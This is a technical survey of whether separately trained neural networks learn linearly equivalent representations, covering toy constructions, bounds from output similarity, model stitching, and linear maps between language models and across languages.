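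A harder problem is that agreement between networks doesn't settle what their representations are about. Suppose two networks both respond to wolves in bad light as they do to dogs. They could both be representing dogs and mistaking the wolves for them, or both representing a category that includes dogs and dimly lit wolves. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on correlations can't solve it. The paper suggests studying how a representation is used in tasks. *The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, proposes using astronomical data, because researchers can check the networks' representations of galaxies against physical quantities that astronomers already measure.

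### A line and the same line bent into an arc

Two networks can agree on every neighbourhood even if no linear map fits well between them. Take seven descriptions of the weather, numbered from −3 for freezing to 3 for scorching, with 0 for mild. Network 1 has one neuron, whose activation is the number itself. Network 2 has two neurons and bends the line into an arc of a circle, in steps of 40 degrees:

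g(x) = (cos 40x°, sin 40x°)

| Weather | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | (−0.50, −0.87) |
| −2 | −2 | (0.17, −0.98) |
| −1 | −1 | (0.77, −0.64) |
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0.77, 0.64) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.17, 0.98) |
| 3 | 3 | (−0.50, 0.87) |

Every description has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, so the overlap is 1. But the best linear map from network 1 to network 2 has an R² of only 0.60. It explains 91% of the variance of the second neuron and none of the variance of the first, which has the same activation for x and −x. If a longer line were wound into a spiral with many turns, R² would be close to zero, but the neighbours would still match as long as the turns were further apart than neighbouring points.

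Conversely, a linear map fits the sheared photographs of cars and cats perfectly, even though the shear changed which photographs were closest together. Agreement on neighbours therefore neither implies linear equivalence nor follows from it.

Shared neighbours are enough for any method that uses only the neighbours. A search for the two descriptions most similar to "mild" returns the same results in both networks. So does a classifier that gives each input the most common label among its neighbours, or a clustering method that groups inputs by linking each one to its nearest neighbours. In practice, the benefit depends on the amount of overlap. With an overlap of 0.135, two searches that each return ten pictures would have only one or two in common, though the rest might come from the same broad categories.

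Probes and steering vectors need more than shared neighbourhoods. In network 2, a linear probe can detect mild weather by checking whether the first neuron's activation is above 0.9. No linear probe can do this in network 1, because any threshold that includes 0 also includes everything on one side of it. Steering, by contrast, works in network 1, where adding 1 makes any description one step warmer. In network 2, the step from −3 to −2 is (0.67, −0.12) and the step from 2 to 3 is (−0.67, −0.12), so no single vector makes every description one step warmer.

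## What fails in theory when the map is only approximately linear

Mathematicians can treat isomorphic structures as the same partly because isomorphism is an equivalence relation. Every structure is isomorphic to itself, every isomorphism has an inverse, and if X is isomorphic to Y and Y to Z, then X is isomorphic to Z. Linearly equivalent representations have the last property because if XA = Y and YB = Z, then XAB = Z. Researchers can therefore sort such representations into classes, and anything they can decode from one member of a class with a linear probe, they can also decode from the others.

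Separately trained networks are almost never exactly linearly equivalent, so in practice people use a looser criterion, such as a linear map that fits with an R² of at least 0.90, but this criterion does not define an equivalence relation.

### Six networks in a row

Take two uncorrelated signals, u and v, each with variance 1, and six networks with one neuron each. The first network's neuron is u. Each later network's neuron is turned another 18.4 degrees towards v, so after k steps it is

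cos(18.4k°)u + sin(18.4k°)v.

R² between two such neurons is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

| Steps apart | R² of the best linear map |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

A linear map can undo a rotation within a layer, but it can't undo this one, because no neuron in the first network carries v. The same happens in wider layers if each neuron rotates towards its own new signal.

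If an R² of 0.90 were enough for two representations to count as the same, each network in the row would have the same representation as its neighbours, but the two at the ends would have almost nothing in common. Dividing the row into two classes doesn't help, because any division separates a pair of neighbours that passes the test. Replacing R² with a proper distance such as the angle doesn't help either. The triangle inequality guarantees only that two steps of 18.4 degrees add up to at most 36.9 degrees, and here they reach that limit.

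For layers of any width, let E = Y − XA be the misfit of the first map and F = Z − YB the misfit of the second. Then Z − XAB = F + EB, so

‖Z − XAB‖ ≤ ‖F‖ + b‖E‖,

where b is the most that B stretches any vector. The errors can add up, and B can magnify the earlier one. For two steps along the row, this bound guarantees an R² of 0.62. The combined map actually gets 0.63, and a map fitted directly between the two networks gets 0.64.

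Fits don't have to decay this fast. If each network in the chain replaced a tenth of its variance with fresh noise, R² would be 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. If all the networks shared one signal and each added its own private noise, direct fits wouldn't decay along the chain. Any two networks could have an R² of 0.90, and translating through a third would lower it only to 0.898.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that mapping through an intermediate model often gives a different result from mapping directly, which makes translation over several steps unreliable. It proposes fitting one map from each model into a shared space and translating through it. This makes the translations consistent with each other by design, but not necessarily accurate.

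*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) describes a chain of maps from a vision model to one text model and then to another, each fitted on only 20 matched pairs. The combined map ranked the correct text first for 0.3% of images, compared with 1.3% for a direct map and 0.1% for guessing. This is weak evidence about chains of good maps, because even the direct map was so poor.

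*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives evidence to the contrary. It covers models that learn to match images with text and whose representations are related by rotations and reflections. For every set of three models, mapping from one to another through the third worked almost as well as mapping directly. Models that share a signal but each have their own noise would produce this result.

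### A weak signal can disappear

Suppose a layer has one neuron for the language of a sentence, with activation 10 for English and −10 for French, and another for negation, with activation 1 if the sentence contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally common, so the neurons have variances of 100 and 1. Another network's layer encodes the language perfectly but has no information about negation. The best linear map from that layer to the first has an R² of 1 − 1/101, or 0.99, but predicting negation from the mapped activations is no better than guessing.

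Yet the next layer can amplify a weak signal, and the whole meaning of the sentence may depend on this one.

How much a given R² guarantees about a readout depends on how much of the layer's variance lies along the readout's direction. Take a readout of Y with weights w, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Its error is Ew, which can be as large as the whole misfit E but no larger. If s is the share of the layer's variance along w, then

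R² of the readout ≥ 1 − (1 − R² of the layer)/s.

If the layer's R² is 0.99, a readout along a direction with half the variance has an R² of at least 0.98. This lower bound falls to 0.80 for a direction with 5% of the variance, and there is no guarantee for a direction with 1% or less. The negation neuron has just under 1%, so there is no guarantee for it. In a layer of 768 neurons, the average direction has 0.13% of the variance, so the layer's R² would have to exceed 0.9987 to guarantee anything about a typical readout.

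That is the worst case, in which the whole misfit falls on one readout. If the misfit were spread over all directions in proportion to their variance, every readout would have an R² of 0.99. A single R² for the whole layer can't distinguish these cases, but CCA can, as long as noise in the weak directions doesn't distort its results. The most direct check is to test the readouts of interest.

### Errors on the way back

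An exact isomorphism works equally well in both directions. For an approximate one, the way back can be much worse.

Suppose network 1 has two uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1. Network 2 has the same first neuron, but its second neuron is network 1's second neuron divided by 100, plus noise as large as that shrunken signal. The best map from network 1 to network 2 keeps the first neuron and divides the second by 100. Its R² is 0.9999 because the noise is tiny compared with the first neuron.

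The inverse map multiplies both the second neuron's signal and its noise by 100. The noise is as large as the recovered signal, so R² is 0 for that neuron and 0.5 for the pair. Fitting a separate map from network 2 to network 1 raises R² to 0.5 for the neuron and 0.75 for the pair, because least squares shrinks noisy predictions towards the mean. But the two maps are no longer inverses, and mapping from network 1 to network 2 and back halves the second neuron's signal.

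In general, if a is the least that A stretches any vector, then

‖YA⁻¹ − X‖ ≤ ‖E‖/a.

Invertibility guarantees only that a is above zero. Almost any square matrix from a least-squares fit is invertible, so saying that an invertible map approximately relates two networks means little. The condition number is more useful. It is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. The relative error in mapping back is at most the condition number times the relative error in mapping forward. In this example the condition number is 100.

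### Nearly equal outputs

The strongest theoretical reason to expect linear maps between networks was the theorem that networks with equal output probabilities have linearly equivalent final layers, provided there are enough labels. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities does not guarantee that the final layers are close to linearly equivalent.

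If P and Q are the probabilities that two networks assign to the labels, the KL divergence for an input x is

KL = Σ P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)],

summed over all labels y and then averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities are equal. It is also the natural measure to try, because the usual training loss is the KL divergence between the data and the network, plus a constant.

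KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it can be small even when two networks disagree strongly about unlikely labels. Suppose that two networks classify a picture of a cat, and both give "cat" a probability of 98%. One gives "dog" 1.9% and "lorry" 0.1%, and the other gives "dog" 0.1% and "lorry" 1.9%. The KL divergence is 0.053. If the probabilities of "dog" and "lorry" were a thousand times smaller in both networks, it would be only 0.00005. But the log-ratio of "dog" to "lorry" would still differ by 5.9 between the networks, and the proof of the exact theorem depends on the log-ratios being equal.

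Nielsen and colleagues turned this weakness into a construction:

1. Start with a network whose output weight vectors, one for each label, all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. The activations for each label's inputs form a cluster near that label's vector.
2. Make a second network by giving the labels each other's output vectors, and move each cluster along with its label. Every input is then at the same angle to the correct label's vector as before.
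3. Increase ρ in both networks and leave the activations alone.

As ρ grows, the probability that each network assigns to the correct label approaches 1, so the KL divergence goes to zero. But the clusters have changed places, and for some reorderings no linear map can restore their original positions.

For example, suppose two networks have to name the number they receive, from 0 to 4. One places the numbers on the first of the two pentagons and the other on the second, and each output vector points in the same direction as the activations for its number. When ρ is 3, both networks give the correct number a probability of 79%, and the KL divergence between their outputs is 0.65. When ρ is 18, the probability is above 99.999% and the KL divergence is 0.00016. The best linear map between the activations has an R² of 0 for every ρ.

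Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of networks like this and measured the average CCA correlation between their activations.

| Length of output vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A KL divergence of exactly zero guarantees a perfect linear map, but even at 0.0001 the representations may have no linear relation at all. So two networks trained on data with one correct label per input can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated final layers.

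### Two classifiers with the same loss

The construction shows that this effect is possible, but not that training produces it. To look for it in trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with only two neurons in the final layer so that they could plot the activations. Images of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as lorries and cars, were neighbours in every network, but others had different neighbours in different networks. In one network the lorries lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation between their final layers was only 0.55.

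This pair is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply linearly equivalent representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the simulation. They did equally well on average but often disagreed about particular images. The layer also has only two neurons, so the ten clusters lie in a plane, where each can have only a few neighbours. Training therefore has to settle on some arrangement, which a wider layer might not require.

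Widening the hidden layers did seem to help. In a simpler task with points in a plane, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five hidden-layer widths, from 16 to 256 neurons, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The final layer always had two neurons. Networks with wider hidden layers had more similar final representations, and the similarity varied less from one pair of networks to another.

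### A distance that counts unlikely labels

If KL is the wrong way to compare outputs, the proof of the exact theorem suggests a better one. As before, let f(x) and g(x) be the final activations of the two networks, and let U and V hold the differences between their output weights, so that the log-ratios are f(x)U and g(x)V. Divide each log-ratio by its standard deviation over the inputs, which amounts to multiplying by diagonal matrices S and S′. Let e(x) be whatever difference remains:

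f(x)US = g(x)VS′ + e(x)

Multiplying by the inverse of US gives

f(x) = g(x)VS′(US)⁻¹ + e(x)(US)⁻¹.

The representations are thus related by a linear map plus an error that depends on how much the scaled log-ratios disagree. If e(x) is the same for every input, the error is only a constant offset, so only the variation in e(x) matters.

Nielsen and colleagues built their log-likelihood variance distance on this. For each label, they divide each network's log-probabilities by their standard deviation over all inputs, subtract one network's results from the other's, and take the standard deviation of the difference over all inputs. They do the same for the reference label, then repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest of these numbers. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, compare the standard deviations themselves, so that the distance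 is zero only for equal outputs. An unlikely label counts as much as a likely one, so the distance stayed at about 1.32 in every row of the simulation while KL fell sharply.

They then proved that a small distance does force similar representations. If the final layers have M neurons and the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most

2Mε.

The dissimilarity is calculated by converting both networks' activations into scaled log-ratios, pairing the directions that vary together most strongly, and subtracting the average covariance of the pairs from 1. The same is done for the output weights, and the larger result is used. The dissimilarity is 0 for linearly equivalent networks with equal outputs and cannot exceed 1.

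The dissimilarity can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two neurons and 0.00065 for the 768 neurons of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem guarantees only that their dissimilarity is at most 6.2. Nielsen and colleagues found that the measured dissimilarity rises more slowly than the bound and seems to follow the distance even where the bound is uninformative, so they expect a tighter bound exists.

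### Matching the scores

A simpler distance compares the scores that go into each network's softmax. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* centres each input's scores on zero and takes the root mean square difference between the networks, d. If the final layers have M neurons, then

mean CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the scores along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. This is the problem of weak signals again. With two neurons and d² = 0.1, the bound guarantees a correlation of 0.95 if μ is 1. If μ is 0.01, it guarantees nothing.

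A small KL divergence does limit d if neither network gives any label a probability below some floor τ. But the upper bound on d² is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't be higher than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A better proof won't lower the multiplier much, because the bound's dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

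The difference between KL and score distance matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. One experiment used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students copied only its class outputs. The experiment then tested whether linear probes could read the attributes from the students' final layers. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

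| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of probes | Mean CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL classified the birds slightly better than its teacher but lost nearly all the other information that a probe could read. The comparison is imperfect because the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL, perhaps because training on KL was harder to complete. The other two students' mean correlation with the teacher was 0.99, but probes on their final layers were still 17 to 20 percentage points less accurate than probes on the teacher's.

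### Earlier layers

All these results concern the final layer. For earlier layers, the guarantee from Nelson and colleagues depends on how much the later layers distort distances.

Suppose that two networks have the same outputs, and that in both of them the later layers stretch or shrink the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L. To translate from network 1's layer to network 2's, run network 1's later layers forwards to the shared output, then run network 2's later layers backwards. Each half of the trip changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole trip changes them by at most (1 + L)², which is 1 + 2L + L². A map that nearly preserves all distances must lie near a rigid map, meaning a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The result is that some rigid map carries one layer onto the other with an error, on the worst input, of at most

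c√(2L + L²)Δ.

Here Δ is the greatest distance between any two activations in the layer, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The square root makes the bound large even when the distortion L is small. For L = 0.01, √(2L + L²) is 0.14, so a 1% distortion allows an error of 14% of Δ even before multiplying by c. For L = 0.1, the square root is 0.46. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, which raises the bounds to 2.7Δ and 8.6Δ. Neither is informative, since lining up a single input and ignoring the rest already keeps the error to about 2Δ. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of Δ in three dimensions, L would have to be below about 0.000014.

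Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Väisälä (2001), in *A survey of nearisometries*, gives the example of a straight line segment bent slightly in the middle. If the bend changes distances by at most a small amount ε, the bent line is still at least √ε/2 away from every rigid copy of the original. When the points fill a ball in n dimensions, the error is at most 10n^(3/2) times the change in distances, with no square root. But n^(3/2) is very large for a wide layer, and Väisälä cites a proof by Eva Matoušková that the factor has to grow with the dimension. Given enough dimensions, even a map that distorts distances by an arbitrarily small amount can be at least 0.7 of the ball's radius away from every rigid map. These results are about the worst input, and the average error could be much smaller.

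The theorem also assumes that the later layers are smooth and never send two different activations to the same point, and that the activations fill a convex region, one without gaps or dents. Convexity matters because if the activations came in separate clusters, as they did in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the later layers could move whole clusters without changing any distance inside them, and L would be 0 even though the clusters had moved.

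Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small autoencoders, networks that here compressed images of handwritten digits into two numbers and then reconstructed them. The nonlinear function in each layer had an adjustable slope for negative inputs, which controlled how much the later layers could distort distances. When the distortion was smaller, pairs of networks trained from different starting weights matched better after a rigid map, as the theorem predicts. However, at the setting with the least distortion, the networks were entirely linear.

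They also compared pairs of pretrained models. For each pair, they fitted three kinds of map and divided the average error by Δ.

| Pair of models | Matching neurons one to one | Rigid map and rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
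| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

These errors look small partly because they are fractions of Δ, the distance between the two most extreme activations. If a typical activation in Pythia were half of Δ from the mean, an error of 0.131 would correspond to an R² of roughly 0.93. If a few outliers made Δ so large that a typical activation was only a fifth of Δ from the mean, R² would be about 0.57. The researchers also measured the errors on the data they used to fit the maps, which favours the linear maps because they have the most adjustable weights.

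For Pythia and ResNet-18, the comparison used the layer just before the output, which the older theorem covers. Only the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, test the new theorem about earlier layers. That theorem predicts that a rigid map will nearly suffice for them, but allowing any linear map cut their error by more than half, compared with 13% for Pythia. The autoencoders' later layers may therefore distort distances too much for the theorem to explain why the representations match. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is difficult to measure in practice.

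## How well linear maps between trained models work

Many researchers believe that linear maps fit trained models much better than any theorem guarantees, and they may be right. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, for example, argues that two models' representations are nearly isomorphic if a simple linear map can align them.

Whether a map succeeds depends on the test. Researchers can measure the variance it explains (R²), check whether a model still works when it runs on activations translated from another model, or check whether something specific carries over, such as a probe, a steering vector or a fact. These tests can give different results. A map with a high R² may lose a weak signal that the next layer needs, while the errors behind a low R² may be mostly in directions that don't matter for the task.

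### Stitching two networks together

To find out whether one network can run on another's activations, researchers stitch the two together:

1. Take two trained networks, choose a layer in each, and freeze all the weights.
2. Keep the first network, the source, up to its chosen layer. Keep the second network, the receiver, from just after its chosen layer.
3. Join the two parts with a linear map, usually with a constant offset. Image networks typically apply the same map at every position in the picture, and transformers apply it to every token.
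4. Fit this map and nothing else.
5. Run new inputs through the combined network, and compare its performance with that of the intact receiver.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) proposed it as a general way to compare networks, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues used it for the same purpose that year. In both 2021 studies, networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that successful networks learn similar representations.

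### When the stitch solves the task by itself

There are two main ways to fit the map. Task training adjusts it until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching uses least squares to fit the translated activations to the receiver's own, without using the answers.

Task training can make very different layers look interchangeable, as Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a small vision transformer, then stitched layers both within and between networks. Within a network, the best match for a layer should be the layer itself, since a map that changes nothing reproduces it exactly. The layer itself was always the best match with direct matching, but with task training it was the best match only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in the transformer.

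To find out why, they trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of task-trained maps from the receiver's own activations, often perfectly, even when the combined network was very accurate. The maps produced abnormal activations that happened to lead to the right answers. This happened even in some cases where the researchers stitched a layer to itself and started training from the identity map.

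Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or photographs. To see how this could work, suppose the noise comes in ten clusters, one for each digit, in a space with at least nine dimensions. Unless the centres of the clusters happen to lie in a lower-dimensional space, a linear map with an offset can send them to any ten points, including ten that the receiver labels 0 to 9. The combined network would then label every digit correctly, even though its first half had never received an image of a digit.

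A task-trained stitch's failure is therefore stronger evidence than its success. Direct matching avoids the problem because it doesn't train the stitch to produce right answers, and when Balogh and Jelasity's directly matched networks performed well, the detectors also classified their translated activations as normal. Direct matching is still an imperfect measure. When they compared separately trained networks, they could identify the corresponding layer from the accuracy of directly matched stitches 66% of the time for ResNet-18 but only 12% for the transformer.

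### Matching activations from different cues

Direct matching can also make networks look more alike than they are. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on the same photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The second network did barely better than chance without the pixel. Yet when they stitched its later layers into the first network, using photographs with the pixel, the combined network agreed closely with the intact one. Late layers tend to group inputs by class, so the map probably only had to match the groups in one network to those in the other.

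To address this, Athanasiadis and colleagues fit the map on synthetic images and test it on real ones. They make each synthetic image by adjusting random noise until the source layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to a real photograph. The receiver may respond to the two images very differently, because it relies on other cues. With this method, agreement for the network that relied on the pixel quickly fell to chance as the stitch moved to later layers. It fell less for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they could judge the method only by whether its results made sense.

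### Small and large language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together smaller and larger language models from the same family. They matched activations directly, at the middle layers for GPT-2 and Pythia and about three quarters of the way up for Gemma 2. The table shows the combined models' next-token loss, which is the average negative log probability they gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

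| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Five of Chen and colleagues' six combinations did clearly worse than either model alone, and the sixth only equalled the smaller model. The combination that starts in the 2B Gemma model and finishes in the 9B model typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model gives it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the combination's performance, but that can't fully explain why five combinations did worse than the weaker model itself.

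They also trained the maps in each pair to undo each other. Translating from the smaller model to the larger one and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence that the models share a representation, because the larger model's layer has room for a complete copy of the smaller model's activations even if the two models have nothing in common.

Probes transferred better than one might expect from the losses. On average over eight tasks, a probe trained on the 70M Pythia model was about as accurate on translated activations from the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. The language-steering vectors worked well for some languages but poorly for others, and steering the format of responses was less successful.

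Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. In GPT-2, features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that track meaning tended to transfer very well or very badly, so an average over features would hide which ones the models share. The transferred autoencoders were worse than ones trained from scratch on the larger model, but in Pythia, using them as a starting point for training cut by 30–50% the computation needed to reach a high level of explained variance.

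### Qwen and Llama

Mapping between models from different companies is a harder test. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted maps between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B at several depths. They sent the translated activations to the receiving model's output head, the final weight matrix that turns activations into token scores. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

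| Depth | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| Second-to-last block | 67% | 0% |
| Last block | 70% | 58% |

On their own, Qwen answered 70% correctly and Llama 58%, so each combination in the bottom row did exactly as well as its source. (In another comparison, the combinations scored 68% and 48%.) The match makes sense because the source does almost all the computation and the receiver contributes only a linear readout. This is evidence that one model's last layer contains linear readouts similar to the other's token scores, as we would expect from the identifiability theorem if the two models gave similar probabilities.

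At the second-to-last block, the map works in one direction and fails completely in the other. Gorbett and Jana suggest that mapping into a wider layer is easier, and Llama's layers have 4,096 dimensions while Qwen's have 3,584. But the difference in width is the same one block later, where both directions work, so width can't be the only reason.

The combined models also wrote answers to open-ended instructions, and other language models scored these out of 10. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens. The best pairs scored about 4 to 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. Direction mattered here too, even though the overlap in tokens is the same either way. Mapping from Mistral-Nemo into Qwen2.5-14B produced text that scored 4.1, while the reverse scored 1.9.

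Gorbett and Jana conclude from the failures at shallower depths that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, but their test doesn't establish this. They seem to have sent activations from halfway through the model straight to the output head, skipping the receiver's remaining layers. The head was trained on activations from the last layer, so Llama's own activations from halfway through might have failed too.

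The paper also reports that the maps fitted the training data at every depth with an error of about 10⁻¹². This is probably the numerical error in solving the least-squares equations. It can't be the misfit in the usual sense, because with 1.55 million pairs of tokens and only a few thousand weights for each output, a map could fit that well only if the layers were almost exactly linearly equivalent.

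Chen and colleagues used linear maps to connect the middle layers of one GPT-2 model to those of another. The mapped activations then ran through the second model's remaining layers, and this worked fairly well. The result shows some linear compatibility between middle layers, at least within one model family.

### Word vectors and the isomorphism assumption

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that a linear map could bring one language's word vectors close enough to another's to translate individual words. Later researchers usually got better results by restricting the map to rotations and reflections, and some needed no bilingual dictionary. These methods assume that the two vector spaces are approximately isomorphic, in the strong sense that a rotation or reflection maps one onto the other.

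Two papers from 2018 challenged this assumption. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found that it fails for distant languages, and that methods relying on it then translate badly. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger fitted separate linear maps to different regions of the vector space. The maps differed more when the regions were further apart.

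For example, one network placed the weather descriptions on a line and another placed them on an arc. Any short piece of the arc is nearly straight, so a linear map fits it well. But the arc changes direction, so each piece needs a different map, and a single map for the whole arc fits less well than separate maps would.

### Models that each know one language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about whole language models. They fitted maps between the activations of small transformers, each trained on text in one of nine languages, using about 4,000 translated sentences. They tested whether each mapped activation vector was closest to the vector for the sentence's translation in the other language. The table shows the last-layer averages over all 36 language pairs.

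| Map | Correct sentence ranked first | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Any linear map, with an offset | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small nonlinear network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

More flexible maps had smaller errors but found the right sentence less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because rotations preserve the angles between vectors, and the search for the closest sentence compared only angles. The nonlinear network did no better than a linear map, though it might have done better with more training sentences.

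The contrast between retrieval and fit is even sharper at layer 8 of 12, where a rotation from the English model to the French one ranked the correct sentence first 98% of the time. But for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the norm of the misfit was 0.79 to 0.93 times the norm of the target activations. The misfit's sum of squares was therefore 62% to 86% of the target activations' sum of squares, so if the activations were centred, R² would be between 0.14 and 0.38.

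Most of the misfit lies in directions where the target's activations vary little. Between 88% and 93% of it is outside the ten directions in which they vary most, and about 70% is outside the top 50.

Rotations are bound to produce errors like this, because they can't shrink a poor prediction. Suppose that the source's prediction and the target both have variance 1 along some direction, and their correlation is r. Least squares multiplies the prediction by r, which gives an R² of r². A rotation has to leave the prediction at full size, so the misfit has variance 2 − 2r and

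R² = 1 − (2 − 2r) = 2r − 1.

If r is 0.3, the least-squares map explains 9% of the variance, but the rotation has an R² of −0.4. A rotation can therefore fit poorly overall when many directions are weakly related, even if the main directions match well.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this misfit may not matter if it lies in directions the model doesn't use. Their patching experiment is a better test of this than low variance alone, because a model can use a low-variance direction, as in the earlier example of the weak negation signal.

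In that experiment, the English model might read "The capital of France is" while the German model reads the German for "The capital of Japan is". The researchers replace the German model's activations at the word for Japan with rotated English activations from the word "France", in every layer from a chosen one upwards. They check whether the German model gives a higher probability to Paris. They didn't refit the rotations for this task.

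Across five target languages, this succeeded 66–85% of the time. Activations from the target model itself, which set a ceiling for any translation, succeeded 76–98% of the time, and random activations about 50%. English activations without a rotation did worse than random ones. The researchers chose the best-performing starting layer for each language, but German still reached 80% with a fixed one. Success means only that Paris became more likely, which is easier than making it the model's answer. Even so, the results show that the rotation carries information the German model can use.

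The distance between languages also matters for these models, as it does for word vectors. The CKA between last layers was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and it tended to be lower for languages with less similar syntax.

### Correcting one model with another's activations

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) used linear maps to correct small models' mistakes. The study paired five larger "teacher" models with four smaller "students", mostly from different families. For each question that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, the researchers used a linear map to translate the teacher's activation, then blended the result into the student's activation as the student generated its answer. On average, this corrected about 25% of the mistakes on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

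These rates are for the best of 128 combinations of layers and blending strength for each pair of models, so luck probably raised them. Random changes to a model's activations can also correct some wrong answers. The researchers intervened only on questions the student had got wrong, so the rates don't measure how many right answers the method would make wrong.

R² didn't predict how often the corrections worked (the correlation was −0.07). Armstrong and colleagues infer that pointing the activation in the right direction matters more than explaining its variance. But each pair's best R² on TruthfulQA was between 0.62 and 0.68, a range so narrow that a real relationship would be hard to detect.

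As in the earlier comparison of 11 language models, maps fitted on one kind of question failed on the other. For all 20 pairs, the map fitted on TruthfulQA had a negative R² on GSM8K, averaging −3.83. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the activation space, but there are simpler explanations. For example, they fitted each map on only 200 questions, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in the teachers' layers.

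A constant error could also explain most of the collapse. On new TruthfulQA questions, the average R² was 0.34, so the squared error was 66% of the variance. Suppose the map had the same error on GSM8K, but also got the average activation wrong by twice the typical distance of an activation from that average. The squared error would then be 0.66 + 4 = 4.66 times the variance, and R² would be −3.66. Centring the activations separately for each kind of question would show how much of the collapse is due to this constant error.

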